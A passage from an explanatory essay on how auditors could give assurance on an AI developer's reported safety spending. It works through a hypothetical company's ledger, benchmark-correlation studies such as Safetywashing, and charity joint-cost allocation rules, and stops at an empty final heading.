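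Whether a measure is relevant depends on the decision it informs. If a company had promised to return every customer's call, the number of calls returned would be the right thing to measure, whether or not the customers ended up happy. Someone checking whether a developer kept a promise about resources needs to know what resources it provided. The one-third demand concerns money, so a properly defined version of Northmere's 15% would be directly relevant to it and would show that the company fell well short. That figure would not be relevant to a pledge made in compute, like OpenAI's, for which Northmere's 10% of research compute would be the better starting point.

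The objection is easier to answer under the American wording, since a definition of spending is plainly relevant to spending. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner has to identify someone whose decision the figure would help, which isn't difficult if there is a pledge, a grant condition or a proposed rule. The case for relevance is weaker if Northmere only wants a reassuring number for its website, though an investor or a prospective employee might still want to know how the company divides its money.

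Assurance on safety spending is therefore still possible, but the objection limits what the figure can be used for. If Northmere presented the 15% under a heading such as "How safe are our models?", the practitioner would have to consider whether the presentation was misleading, even if the arithmetic was correct. Paragraph A56 also mentions that a client may want to associate the practitioner's name with the subject inappropriately. An advertisement that described Northmere's models as "independently assured" on the basis of a spending report would be a clear example.

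### Asking for less assurance

A company whose definition fails the test may ask for limited assurance instead, but under paragraph A10 of ISAE 3000 the criteria have to pass the same test for both limited and reasonable assurance. The PCAOB similarly considers a review inappropriate if an examination is impossible because competent people using the same criteria would get materially different results.

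For limited assurance, the practitioner might question Northmere's engineers about their compute logs and look for odd patterns, without testing the controls over the logs in detail. But Northmere's sentence allows any figure from 10% to 22.7%, and less checking doesn't narrow that range.

For the same reason, a developer can't justify publishing loose criteria in its first year by saying it only asked for a review. It may have good reasons to start with limited assurance, such as cost or immature controls, but the definition has to be ready from the start.

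### Attesting one part

Narrowing the claim is more promising. Under paragraph A36, if suitable criteria exist for one aspect of the subject but not the whole, the practitioner can report on that aspect alone. The report may need to explain that it does not cover the rest.

Northmere's grants are the best candidate. The company could claim that it "paid $10 million last year to outside researchers under its AI safety grants programme", and define this as payments made during the year to recipients that Northmere does not own or control. Two accountants would get the same total from the payment records. They would not have to settle the meaning of "AI safety", because the phrase is part of the programme's name, but they would still have to check that the name was not misleading. If half of the grants paid for research into making models faster, the claim would be misleading even if the total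 were accurate.

Another option is to report the number of people in the safety teams. An auditor could easily check "We employed 100 people in our safety teams at the end of the year" against payroll and organisation charts, as long as Northmere defines the teams. The figure is less informative than it seems, because people in those teams may spend part of their time on product work. The $40 million of safety compute would be much harder to attest on its own, because it depends on the same classifications that caused the original problem.

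This approach lets a company report only the part of its safety spending that looks best. Suppose that in the previous year Northmere had spent $5 million on grants, $60 million on safety compute and $40 million on its safety teams, or $105 million in total. Its grants then doubled to $10 million, while its overall safety spending fell by about 14%, to $90 million. A statement that "our support for outside safety research doubled" would be true, and a practitioner could confirm it, but it would mislead many readers about Northmere's overall safety spending.

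Under paragraph A44, a practitioner asked to report on one part of a broader subject may need to consider whether information about that part is likely to meet the needs of the users as a group, and how the company will present and distribute it. The standard's example is a company that reports on programmes with good environmental results but leaves out more significant programmes with less favourable ones. Paragraph A56 adds the question of why the company excluded the rest. A company could reasonably answer that it can't yet measure its compute reliably, but this is less convincing if it already quotes compute figures in its recruitment material.

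A practitioner satisfied on these points could report on the grants alone. The safest presentation would state plainly alongside the grants that they are one part of Northmere's safety work, that the report does not cover the rest, and that total safety spending may have moved in the opposite direction. If Northmere refused to include this statement, its refusal would be evidence about why it had chosen the grants.

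### When the definition fails before acceptance

If the definition fails the test before the practitioner has accepted the engagement, paragraph 25 requires a discussion with the party that wants to hire them. This is often the most useful stage, because Northmere can still change its definition. It might list the kinds of work that count, fix the denominator, add a rule for shared costs and publish all of this with the figure. The practitioner would then test the new version.

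If Northmere can't or won't make the changes, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement. The American position is similar. Under the AICPA standard from which the PCAOB's text comes, a practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable should decline the engagement, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

ISAE 3000 makes an exception for engagements required by law. If a government ordered AI developers to obtain assurance on their safety spending without defining the term, a practitioner might have to do the work anyway, but could not then state in the report that it followed ISAE 3000 or any related standard. It would be better for the developer to write down how it had interpreted the law. According to ICAEW, the practitioner can then use the law and the written interpretation together as the criteria, if the combination is precise enough.

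The public will rarely learn of a refusal. Paragraph 25 does not require the practitioner to announce it, and professional ethics include a duty of confidentiality. Northmere could leave the 15% on its website with no assurance report, and readers would not know whether a practitioner had rejected the definition or the company had never sought assurance. Northmere could also approach another firm, which might accept the definition in good faith, since the PCAOB accepts that practitioners will not always agree on whether criteria are precise enough.

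### When the problem appears later

Some definitions look suitable until someone tries to use them. Suppose Northmere replaces its sentence with a longer definition that counts compute jobs "whose main purpose is safety", and the practitioner accepts the engagement. The practitioner then finds that one group of engineers assigns the launch tests to safety because the tests check for dangerous behaviour, while another assigns identical tests to product development because a product team requested them. Both groups believe they are following the definition.

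Paragraph 42 requires the practitioner to discuss the problem with the company and determine whether they can resolve it, whether it is appropriate to continue, and whether and how to mention the matter in the report. Northmere may be able to resolve the problem by adding a rule for launch tests, applying it to the whole year and recalculating the figure. The practitioner would need to make sure that Northmere did not choose a rule just because it kept the figure at 15%.

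If the criteria remain unsuitable, paragraph 43 requires the practitioner to consider withdrawing, where the law allows it. A practitioner who stays can't issue a clean report and must instead give a qualified conclusion (accepting the figure except for a specified problem), an adverse conclusion (rejecting the figure), or a disclaimer (stating that they can't reach a conclusion).

The right conclusion would depend on how much of the figure the problem affected and whether it was likely to mislead people. If only the $20 million of launch tests was in doubt, a qualified conclusion might be enough, although some practitioners would consider that amount too large because it is more than a fifth of Northmere's safety spending. An adverse conclusion would suit a definition that gave readers a badly distorted picture, such as the one based on course attendance. If the engineers had classified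 most of the compute inconsistently and kept no record of their reasons, the practitioner would probably have to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw, since there would be no reliable way to work out the correct figure.

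## Deciding which work counts as safety

Suppose that the following year Northmere raises its research and development spending from $600 million to $1,000 million and starts recording costs by type of work instead of by team. Each line of the new ledger includes the salaries, compute and other costs of that work, so the lines don't match the parts of last year's $90 million.

| Type of work | Cost ($ million) |
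|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 30 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and other post-training | 150 |
| Security of model weights and systems | 60 |
| Misuse monitoring | 40 |
| Everything else | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The first two lines total $50 million, so Northmere could report spending 5% of its research and development budget on safety. Adding security and monitoring raises the total to $150 million, or 15%, and adding post-training as well raises it to $300 million, or 30%. All three percentages are arithmetically correct and come from the same ledger. Northmere would fall short of the demanded one third by $33 million under the broadest count and by $283 million under the narrowest.

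### Human feedback and other post-training

Post-training turns a model that has only learned to predict text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In RLHF, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. This line is $150 million, half of the highest total, so the decision whether to count it as safety affects Northmere's figure more than any other.

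There is a good case for counting RLHF as safety work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which examines the commercial reasons for each kind of safety research, reports that RLHF began as a safety technique and makes chatbots less likely to insult users, produce hate speech or explain how to commit crimes. If Northmere skipped RLHF, it would release a more harmful model.

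Without post-training, however, Northmere would have very little to sell, because a model given a question may simply continue the text, perhaps with more questions. Delaney and colleagues consider usefulness the largest benefit of techniques like RLHF, so Northmere would presumably pay for most of this work even if it had no interest in safety. According to a survey described in *Brainrot* (2026), companies' own idea of "value alignment" covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness and truthfulness. A developer that counted all of its alignment training as safety would therefore be including its efforts to make the model more helpful.

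The two purposes are hard to separate because one round of training can teach a model both to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe and to write a better spreadsheet formula. Northmere could divide the cost between them, as charities do with some shared costs, or leave it out of the safety total, and either choice would be easier to defend than counting the full $150 million.

### Evaluations and red-teaming

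Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as help design a biological weapon or copy itself to another server. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. The case for counting both as safety work is that the results can change what the developer does. For example, Northmere might respond by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or stopping training a model.

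Evaluations also improve a developer's public reputation. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment this summer, partly for its broader set of evaluations. Rewarding breadth is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to run many tests whether or not the results affect any decision. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may also design tests so easy that no model fails them, since a failure would be embarrassing.

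Evaluations can improve the product too. Testers often give a model extra training or tools to find out the most it can do, and what they learn may help the company build more capable systems. Suppose Northmere writes a test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack unaided, and its product engineers adopt the same test to measure progress on autonomous coding. The test would still be useful for safety, but the money spent on it would no longer be only safety spending.

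A definition could deal with some of this by counting only evaluations whose results go to a person or committee with the power to delay a release. An auditor could check this against the minutes. The rule would exclude a test that Northmere ran for a press release, though meeting it would not show whether the committee took the results seriously.

### Security

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief could remove the model's refusals with further training and use it where Northmere could not monitor it, so preventing theft protects the public. The benefit grows with the harm the model could do.

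The weights are also Northmere's most valuable trade secret, and it would guard them even if the model were harmless. Part of the $60 million probably pays for protecting customer data, office networks and staff laptops, which any software company must do. Delaney and colleagues left protection against theft out of their study of safe AI development, although they listed it as another kind of technical work that can reduce risks from AI.

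Ideally, Northmere would count only the security spending beyond what would be worthwhile to protect its profits, but nobody can observe what it would have spent if its models were harmless. It would be more practical to count specific controls, such as isolated servers for the weights and limits on how much data can leave them. If those controls cost $20 million, security would add two percentage points to the safety figure instead of six. The controls would still protect a trade secret, but the figure would exclude spending on laptops.

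### Misuse monitoring

Misuse monitoring means detecting and blocking customers who use a model for things like fraud, cyberattacks or weapons research. Unlike most safety research, it deals with harm that someone is attempting now. If the definition of safety work excluded it, an auditor would count what a developer spends on papers about hypothetical attacks but not what it spends on stopping real ones.

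A definition of safety work based on published research would largely miss moderation and filtering. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities, only four of which address moderation and filtering. Companies do more of this work than they publish, partly because describing the filters could help people evade them.

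One objection is that the same systems catch stolen credit cards, spam and competitors who try to copy the model, all of which cost Northmere money. Another is that monitoring customers is part of running a service, and banks don't call their fraud monitoring research. If Northmere's accountants moved the $40 million out of research and development, that budget would fall to $960 million. The first two lines and security would then total $110 million, or 11.5% of the budget.

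The second objection is more about the denominator than about safety. As with the grants, the $40 million belongs in both the numerator and the denominator or in neither. A developer could still count monitoring as safety spending and compare that spending with total operating costs.

### Interpretability and alignment research

Even the classification of interpretability research as safety work is open to dispute. Such research may eventually let a developer see that a model is deceiving its users or has dangerous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues located concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a language model, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them.

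Understanding a model better can also help its developer improve it. A method that finds the source of unsafe code might help engineers make the model write faster code. Delaney and colleagues consider the economic benefits indirect but possibly significant, and note in a footnote that "there is no clear boundary" between safety and capabilities research.

The overlap between safety and capability work matters for policy as well as for labels. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a regulator that has to fix a developer's safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, fixing the share early made outcomes only slightly worse unless safety work also advanced capability. The model's starting safety share of 5% of compute is an assumption, not an estimate of what any company does, so it doesn't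 support a figure like Northmere's 5%.

Interpretability shouldn't be excluded just because it might have commercial value, since that standard would make Northmere exclude nearly everything in the ledger, including the evaluations. Counting any work that makes models safer in some way would bring in much of the $700 million, since fixing ordinary errors also prevents accidents. The difference between interpretability and RLHF is one of degree. The commercial benefits of RLHF are immediate and large enough to explain most of the spending without reference to safety, while those of interpretability are uncertain and may take years to appear.

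### Measuring the overlap with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments like these with measurements. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark (a standard test of a safety property). A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

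| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
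| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were like this. A company could improve its results on them by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

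The MT-Bench result weakens the case for counting RLHF, because developers use such tests to check whether a model is better aligned with what people want. If Northmere's score rose after it spent $150 million on post-training, that would be poor evidence that the money had made the model safer. Some of the alignment research in the first line has the same problem. Researchers who study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves have often used two difficult question-answering tests, GPQA and QuALITY, which correlated with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%.

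However, these correlations come from comparing different models, so they can't show how a particular project affected a particular model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which they tested as a measure of whether a model's confidence is justified. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it may still be a good way to compare two techniques on the same model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since a badly designed one might measure neither safety nor capability. The models are also more than two years old, so the exact percentages may have changed.

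Later work suggests that safety and capability are at least partly separable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools), found only a partial correlation between the two. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than improvements in general capability would have predicted. This supports counting some post-training as safety work, provided the developer can identify which part was aimed at safety.

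A high safety score is harder to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety property often did not. For refusals and bias, the correlations were frequently close to zero or negative. The paper does not take this as evidence that the tests are badly built, because a concept such as bias may have several separate parts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a similar result for agents, in which four safety benchmarks showed little agreement about twelve models. It also notes that Ren and colleagues did not rerun the same agents under matched conditions, which would separate safety improvements from general ones more directly.

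### How researchers have classified safety work

Several studies have sorted published papers into safety and other work, the closest precedent for Northmere's task. Their definitions of safety work differ for reasons that would also affect a spending figure.

Delaney and colleagues read 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 39% as work on improving human feedback, 24% as interpretability, 13% as robustness (making models behave reliably in unusual situations) and 11% as safety evaluations. The study excluded work on systems already in use. If Northmere used roughly the same criteria, it would count alignment, interpretability, evaluations and post-training as safety, but not security or monitoring. Its safety spending would then be $200 million, or 20%, which is the fourth figure derived from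 the same ledger.

Strauss and colleagues built on this work but included research on deployed systems and treated post-training as alignment. With that scope, Northmere could raise its safety share to 24% by counting monitoring, and to 30% by also counting security. The study found that safety and reliability made up about 16% of the five companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12% at the universities. The 16% is a poor benchmark for Northmere's 15% because it measures papers rather than spending. A small team can write several interpretability papers for less than the price of one large training run, and much of what a company spends on security will never appear in a paper.

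*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the largest of these studies, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. It adopted the narrow meaning of safety common among leading AI developers, which centres on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It compared its labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which searched for keywords and then used a language model to judge the matches. Of 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had labelled as safety, only 27.3% kept that label under Silva's definition. *Whose Safety?* classified most of the rest as work on reliability or ordinary machine learning. The labels differed mainly because the two studies defined safety differently.

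Silva uses the narrow definition to criticise it. None of the 2,182 papers counted as safety named Black communities in its title or abstract, although some research classified as ethics had found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Northmere's ledger has no line for work on discrimination, so any such work is probably in the $700 million. A reader who considers discrimination a safety problem could fairly object that even the 30% figure is incomplete.

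Silva and Anthropic also differ on how to classify work with more than one purpose. Silva's study counts a paper as safety if safety is at least as important as its other goals. If Northmere considered the two purposes of its post-training equally important, Silva's rule would classify all $150 million as safety spending, while Anthropic's rule for ties would classify all of it as capability spending.

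The least reliable of these classifications is also the easiest to misuse, because it compares named companies. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) collected 59 publications from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 from DeepMind's index of papers. Finke gave a Gemini model only their titles, asked for the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else, and counted a publication as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. By these labels, safety's share of publications had been falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind.

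Finke acknowledged that the count treats a short blog post and a year-long research project as equal, and that a post on a company's front page isn't comparable with an entry in an index of papers. In a forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke added that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and that the measured variable had a dubious connection to the one of interest. Readers found that the count had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, which lowered Anthropic's share, and that DeepMind's many papers on other sciences lowered DeepMind's. They also noted that companies publish little of their research on making their best models more capable, which raises the safety share at all three.

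The number of safety papers attributed to a company also depends on how credit is divided. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, found Google DeepMind researchers on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, but these counts include papers that outsiders led. Strauss and colleagues instead credited a company with half a paper if it supplied half of the authors. A developer that pays for part of an outside project would need a similar rule for its spending.

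### Purpose, activity or effect

A definition of safety spending needs a general test for what to include, as well as decisions about particular items. The test could be based on the purpose the company recorded when it approved the work, the nature of the activity, or the effect the work achieved. To compare these options, suppose Northmere spends $5 million training a model to refuse questions about making dangerous viruses.

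Under the purpose test, the $5 million counts if the document approving the project gave safety as the reason. An auditor can check that the document exists, that someone with authority signed it before the work began, and that the money went to that project. The test works well for a project with one clear aim but badly for the $150 million of post-training, where an accurate approval document would probably list both a safer model and a better product as aims.

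The auditor also can't check whether the stated purpose was sincere. Once managers know that a sentence about safety will raise the published figure, they have a reason to add one, so this test is the easiest to exploit by relabeling work. If Northmere has no approval documents from the start of the year, it can't create them afterwards, because a document written in December can only claim what the purpose was when the work began in January.

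The activity test uses a published list of the kinds of work that count as safety. If the list includes "training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons", the $5 million counts regardless of the manager's intent. An auditor can compare the list with training data, compute logs and timesheets, probably with help from an AI specialist. Two auditors with the same list and records should usually agree.

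Silva's validation offers some indirect evidence that people and machines classify papers more consistently by topic than by purpose. Two language models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was at least an equal goal of a paper, and just as often when they sorted papers into groups by topic. But most papers passed the purpose test, so the models would often have agreed on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.46 for purpose and 0.83 for topic.

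The difference may be smaller than it appears, because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other. A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.79 for purpose and 0.84 for topic. The models were also reading abstracts, whereas an auditor would have budgets and project records. Still, the result is unsurprising, since a project description usually makes the topic clearer than the purpose.

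The activity test also has weaknesses. Some activities, such as interpretability, can serve either purpose, and a list written this year may omit safety research invented next year. A precise list can also be biased, like the course-attendance rule. If Northmere's list included "all training with human feedback", half of the spending in its 30% safety figure would be on work it needed to do to sell its product.

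The effect test would count the $5 million only if the model became safer. This is the most attractive test in principle, because it concerns what readers care about and would exclude projects that are safety work in name only. Northmere could attempt it for a single project by testing the model before and after the training. It would need to check that the model refused more of the dangerous questions and had not begun to refuse harmless ones from biology students.

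The effect test fails as a rule for a whole year's spending. Research often has no visible effect for years, and some of it shows that an idea doesn't work. A company that spends $5 million on a promising method has spent that money on safety research even if the method fails. Security and monitoring succeed when something doesn't happen, so their effects are hard to observe. An evaluation doesn't change the model, and it helps only if someone acts on the result.

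There is also no agreed way to measure the effect of safety work. Many safety benchmarks track capability, and others disagree with one another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-5 can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. A developer's models could therefore become more dangerous overall as they became more capable, even if its safety work improved every year. An accountant could not sensibly use such measurements to decide whether last year's spending counted as safety spending.

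An auditor can therefore check the activity test best and the purpose test in part, but can't check the effect test for an annual total. A good definition would probably use a list of activities as its main rule and require a dated record of purpose for activities that could serve safety or another purpose. An interpretability project would then count only if interpretability was on the list and the project's approval document named a safety question it was meant to answer. The document would not prove the company's motives, but the auditor could compare it with the work the team went on to do.

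An auditor could check a list that included RLHF, security and monitoring as easily as one that did not, so whoever writes the list still has to decide whether they count as safety. For Northmere, the most defensible list would include the first two lines, plus the specific controls around the weights and the monitoring of dangerous misuse, but not general post-training. If all the monitoring qualified and the controls cost $20 million, the total would be $110 million, or 11% of the research and development budget.

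## Splitting costs that serve two purposes: rules from charity accounting

Northmere could divide the $150 million cost of its post-training between safety and other purposes, rather than counting all or none of it as safety. American charities have divided shared costs for decades, because they must report their spending on their mission, management and fundraising separately. A letter that explains how to stop smoking and then asks for a donation serves both the mission and fundraising.

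Donors, reporters and ratings agencies follow the share of a charity's spending that goes to programmes, according to Journal of Accountancy's *How NFPs should allocate joint costs* (2014). A charity therefore looks better if it counts the letter as health education, just as Northmere looks better if it counts post-training as safety.

### Spending by purpose in charity accounts

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for American companies and charities, requires charities to report expenses by function, meaning what the money was for. Programme services are the activities that carry out the charity's mission. Management and general covers activities such as running the board, budgeting and record keeping, and fundraising covers persuading people to give money, goods or time.

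A rule change called ASU 2016-14 requires every charity to break these functions down by the nature of the expense, such as salaries or rent. The accountants Hannifin and Lewis explain that the analysis must appear in one place, either in the notes, in the statement of activities (a charity's version of an income statement) or in a separate statement. The change took effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2017. BDO's *Lessons Learned from Implementing ASU 2016-14* reports that the analysis caused more problems than expected, and that preparing it led charities to re-examine how they allocated costs.

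The accounting firm PwC gives an example with three programmes, which this table combines into one column:

| Expense | Programmes | Management and general | Fundraising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $13,025 | $1,130 | $960 | $15,115 |
| Grants to other organisations | $4,750 | – | – | $4,750 |
| Everything else | $10,007 | $908 | $1,190 | $12,105 |
| Total | $27,782 | $2,038 | $2,150 | $31,970 |

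Programmes make up 86.9% of this charity's spending. A similar table for Northmere would split its safety spending into salaries and compute, so readers could tell whether a change in the total came from hiring or from chip prices.

If a charity has an audit, the auditor's opinion covers the financial statements that contain this analysis, so accountants already give reasonable assurance on statements that divide spending by purpose. However, the opinion is on the statements as a whole, and putting a cost in the wrong column doesn't change total expenses. The opinion therefore supports the programme share less strongly than a separate report on that share would.

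Charities report the same split to the tax authority, the IRS, on an annual return called Form 990, with programme expenses in column B, management in column C and fundraising in column D. The form and the audited accounts can legitimately differ. The accounting firm Kahn Litwin gives investment expenses and donated services as common reasons.

Filling in these columns is mostly routine. AICPA's audit and accounting guide *Not-for-Profit Organizations* (2008) recommends that charities assign a cost directly to one function where they can, such as a trip made for a particular programme. If that is impossible or impracticable, the charity allocates the cost among functions, preferably by an objective measure. For example, it might divide the cost of a building according to the floor space each function occupies, and check periodically that the division still matches how people use the building.

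### When a charity may split a shared cost

Activities that combine fundraising with something else have stricter rules. The AICPA issued them in 1998 as SOP 98-2, and they are now in section 958-720 of the FASB's rulebook. A charity can split the shared costs of such a *joint activity* only if the activity passes tests of purpose, audience and content.

To pass the purpose test as a programme, the activity must ask people to do something specific that advances the charity's mission. Under the AICPA guide, a health charity can meet this condition by urging people to stop smoking and suggesting how. Describing the dangers of lung disease is not enough, because the guide treats educating people about a cause as support for fundraising. Asking for a donation doesn't meet the condition either.

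The charity must then consider evidence in a fixed order. The activity fails if most of anyone's pay for working on it depends on the donations it raises. Otherwise, it passes if the charity runs a similar programme without the appeal, in the same medium and on a similar or larger scale. If neither check decides the result, the charity weighs other evidence, such as board minutes, instructions to contractors, staff duties and whether anyone measures the programme's results.

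For the audience test, the guide presumes failure if the recipients include previous donors, or if the charity chose them because they were able or likely to give. The charity can overcome this presumption by showing that a significant reason for choosing them was also that they could use the advice or help achieve the programme's goals. To pass the content test, the material must call for the specific action and explain the need for it and its benefits, unless these are obvious.

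Summaries of these tests can be stricter than the guide itself. Journal of Accountancy states that a fundraising mailing to previous donors would fail the audience test, but under the guide this is a presumption that evidence can overcome. It also states that an activity fails if a commission-based fundraising consultant works on any part of it, but under the guide the activity fails on that ground only if most of the consultant's pay varies with donations. Anyone borrowing the tests for AI spending should work from the full text.

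Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a charity that writes to the parents of all junior high school students about preventing drug abuse and includes a request for money. The mailing passes all three tests. Suppose it costs $100,000, of which $10,000 pays for writing the advice, $5,000 for writing the appeal, and $85,000 for printing and postage. The charity assigns the $10,000 to its programme and the $5,000 to fundraising. It can divide only the joint cost of $85,000 between the two.

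If the charity had instead taken the parents' names from a list of previous donors, the mailing would have failed the audience test. The whole $100,000 would count as fundraising, including the $10,000 for the advice, even though the letter was identical. Under the more lenient rules before 1998, only the joint costs went to fundraising after a failed test, according to a table in the magazine Nonprofit World, so the $10,000 would have remained a programme cost. The old rules also treated public education as a programme whether or not it called for action.

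The default has an exception for things that donors buy. In an AICPA example, a charity sells $100 tickets to a fundraising event that fails the audience test. The dinner costs $25 and the charity has $15 of other costs, $5 of which might otherwise count as management. All $15 counts as fundraising, but the $25 does not, because donors bought the meal with part of the ticket price.

The rules also treat small additions separately. A charity that prints a donation address in a corner of a health leaflet may split the joint costs but doesn't have to. A fundraising letter that adds only a line such as "Continue to pray for" the cause is unlikely to qualify for a split. Similarly, a sentence about safety in a product launch plan would be a poor reason to count part of the launch budget as safety spending.

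While the AICPA was developing SOP 98-2, some commenters thought the default would overstate fundraising costs and others thought it would understate them, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA still expected the new rules to produce more consistent reports than the old ones.

### Three ways to divide the cost

Once an activity passes the tests, the charity still needs a method for dividing the $85,000. The FASB gives examples without prescribing one, according to 415 Group's *Nonprofits must allocate joint costs*. The method must be rational and systematic, produce a reasonable result, and remain the same when the facts are similar. Three methods are common:

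- **Physical units.** The charity divides the cost by units of output, such as lines of text. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates charities, describes this as a line-by-line count. If 80 of the letter's 100 lines are advice, the programme bears 80% of the $85,000, or $68,000.
- **Relative direct cost.** The charity divides the joint cost in proportion to the costs it can already assign. The advice cost $10,000 to write and the appeal $5,000, so the programme bears two thirds, or about $56,700.
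- **Stand-alone cost.** The charity estimates what each part would cost separately. If printing and posting the advice alone would cost $75,000 and the appeal alone $50,000, the programme bears 60%, or $51,000.

The programme's share of the same postage bill therefore ranges from $51,000 to $68,000. Each result could be reasonable, but Journal of Accountancy warns that any of the methods can also produce an unreasonable one. Counting lines, for example, gives a long paragraph of filler more weight than a short request for money in large type.

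A charity that splits joint costs must disclose that it did so, the types of activity involved, the total amount, and how much went to each function. The FASB also encourages it to disclose the amount for each type of activity. ASU 2016-14 added a requirement that charities disclose the methods they use to allocate costs among functions. The law firm Perlman & Perlman notes that a charity must also state on Form 990 whether it reports joint costs under SOP 98-2.

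### Whether charities followed the rules

*Management of financial information in charitable organizations* (Jones and Roberts, 2006) used 708 annual observations of charities from 1992 to 2000 to test whether they adjusted joint-cost allocations to manage the programme ratio, the share of spending that goes to programmes. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) summarises the results as suggesting that charities used allocations to avoid reporting changes in the ratio. This is hard for readers to spot, because a charity whose fundraising had become more expensive could keep its ratio steady by assigning more of the cost of each mailing to programmes. However, most of the data come from before the 1998 rules.

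Other charities reported no fundraising costs at all. A 2004 Urban Institute study, cited by Keating and colleagues, found that only 41.6% of charities that received contributions reported any. Some of the rest may have received gifts without asking, but *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) concluded that inappropriate reporting explained at least part of the pattern. It found charities that reported no fundraising costs even though there was online evidence of activities that were arguably fundraising. Charities were more likely to report zero where donations or managers' pay responded to the programme ratio, which suggests that incentives mattered.

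Keating and colleagues had a more direct test, because some states require professional fundraisers to report how much each telemarketing campaign raised and how much the charity received. They compared these reports with 4,063 annual Form 990 filings by 1,382 organisations. In 27% of the filings, the organisation either appeared to have left out the telemarketer's fee by reporting only the money it received after the fee, or reported no fundraising expense. Of the remaining 2,954 filings, 359 (12%) showed less fundraising expense than the telemarketers' fees alone, so the organisation had apparently put some of the fees in another category.

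These choices can change a charity's programme ratio considerably. In one of the paper's examples, a telemarketer raises $25,000 and keeps $18,750 as its fee. The charity's ratio is 58% if it reports the fee correctly, 66% if it reports half of it as programme spending, and 69% if it leaves the fee out.

The 12% may include some legitimate splits, and the timing of campaigns may explain some of the other mismatches. When the researchers compared one year of telemarketing with three years of Form 990 figures, at least 14% of the filings still appeared to leave out fees, and at least another 4% appeared to move them. The test could also miss misreporting by large charities, whose other donations and fundraising costs could hide the fees. Misreporting was most common among small organisations with little accounting expertise, and the researchers considered inexperience a better explanation than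 deceit. Inexperience would be a less convincing explanation for misreporting by an AI developer with a large finance department.

The evidence on audits is mixed. Organisations subject to an audit requirement were about 34 percentage points less likely to leave out the fees, after adjusting for size and other factors. The requirement had no measurable effect on moving fees to other categories, but nearly all the organisations in that comparison were subject to it, so the comparison had little chance of detecting one. Case studies of nine nonprofits in Nonprofit Accounting Basics' training material found gross errors in audited accounts. One organisation reported no fundraising costs even though it had a part-time employee who worked only on fundraising.

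The 1998 rules had no clear effect on telemarketing either. Keating and colleagues found no significant difference in how often organisations moved fees before and after the change. This is weak evidence that the rules failed, because only 23% of the sample said they used the joint-cost standards and the study covered one type of fundraising. But the result gives no reason to think that publishing better rules is enough to change behaviour.

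Regulators can sometimes correct the figures afterwards. The California Attorney General's Office made the National Veterans Foundation amend its Form 990 because the charity had split joint costs without meeting the requirements. The amended form showed much lower programme spending.

Later research found that charities that manipulate only one expense line mostly choose "other expenses", a mixture that is hard for outsiders to evaluate. Accounting and legal fees are among the lines they manipulate least. Northmere's ledger has $700 million under "everything else". That line would deserve the same suspicion if costs started moving from it to safety.

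### Dividing Northmere's post-training costs

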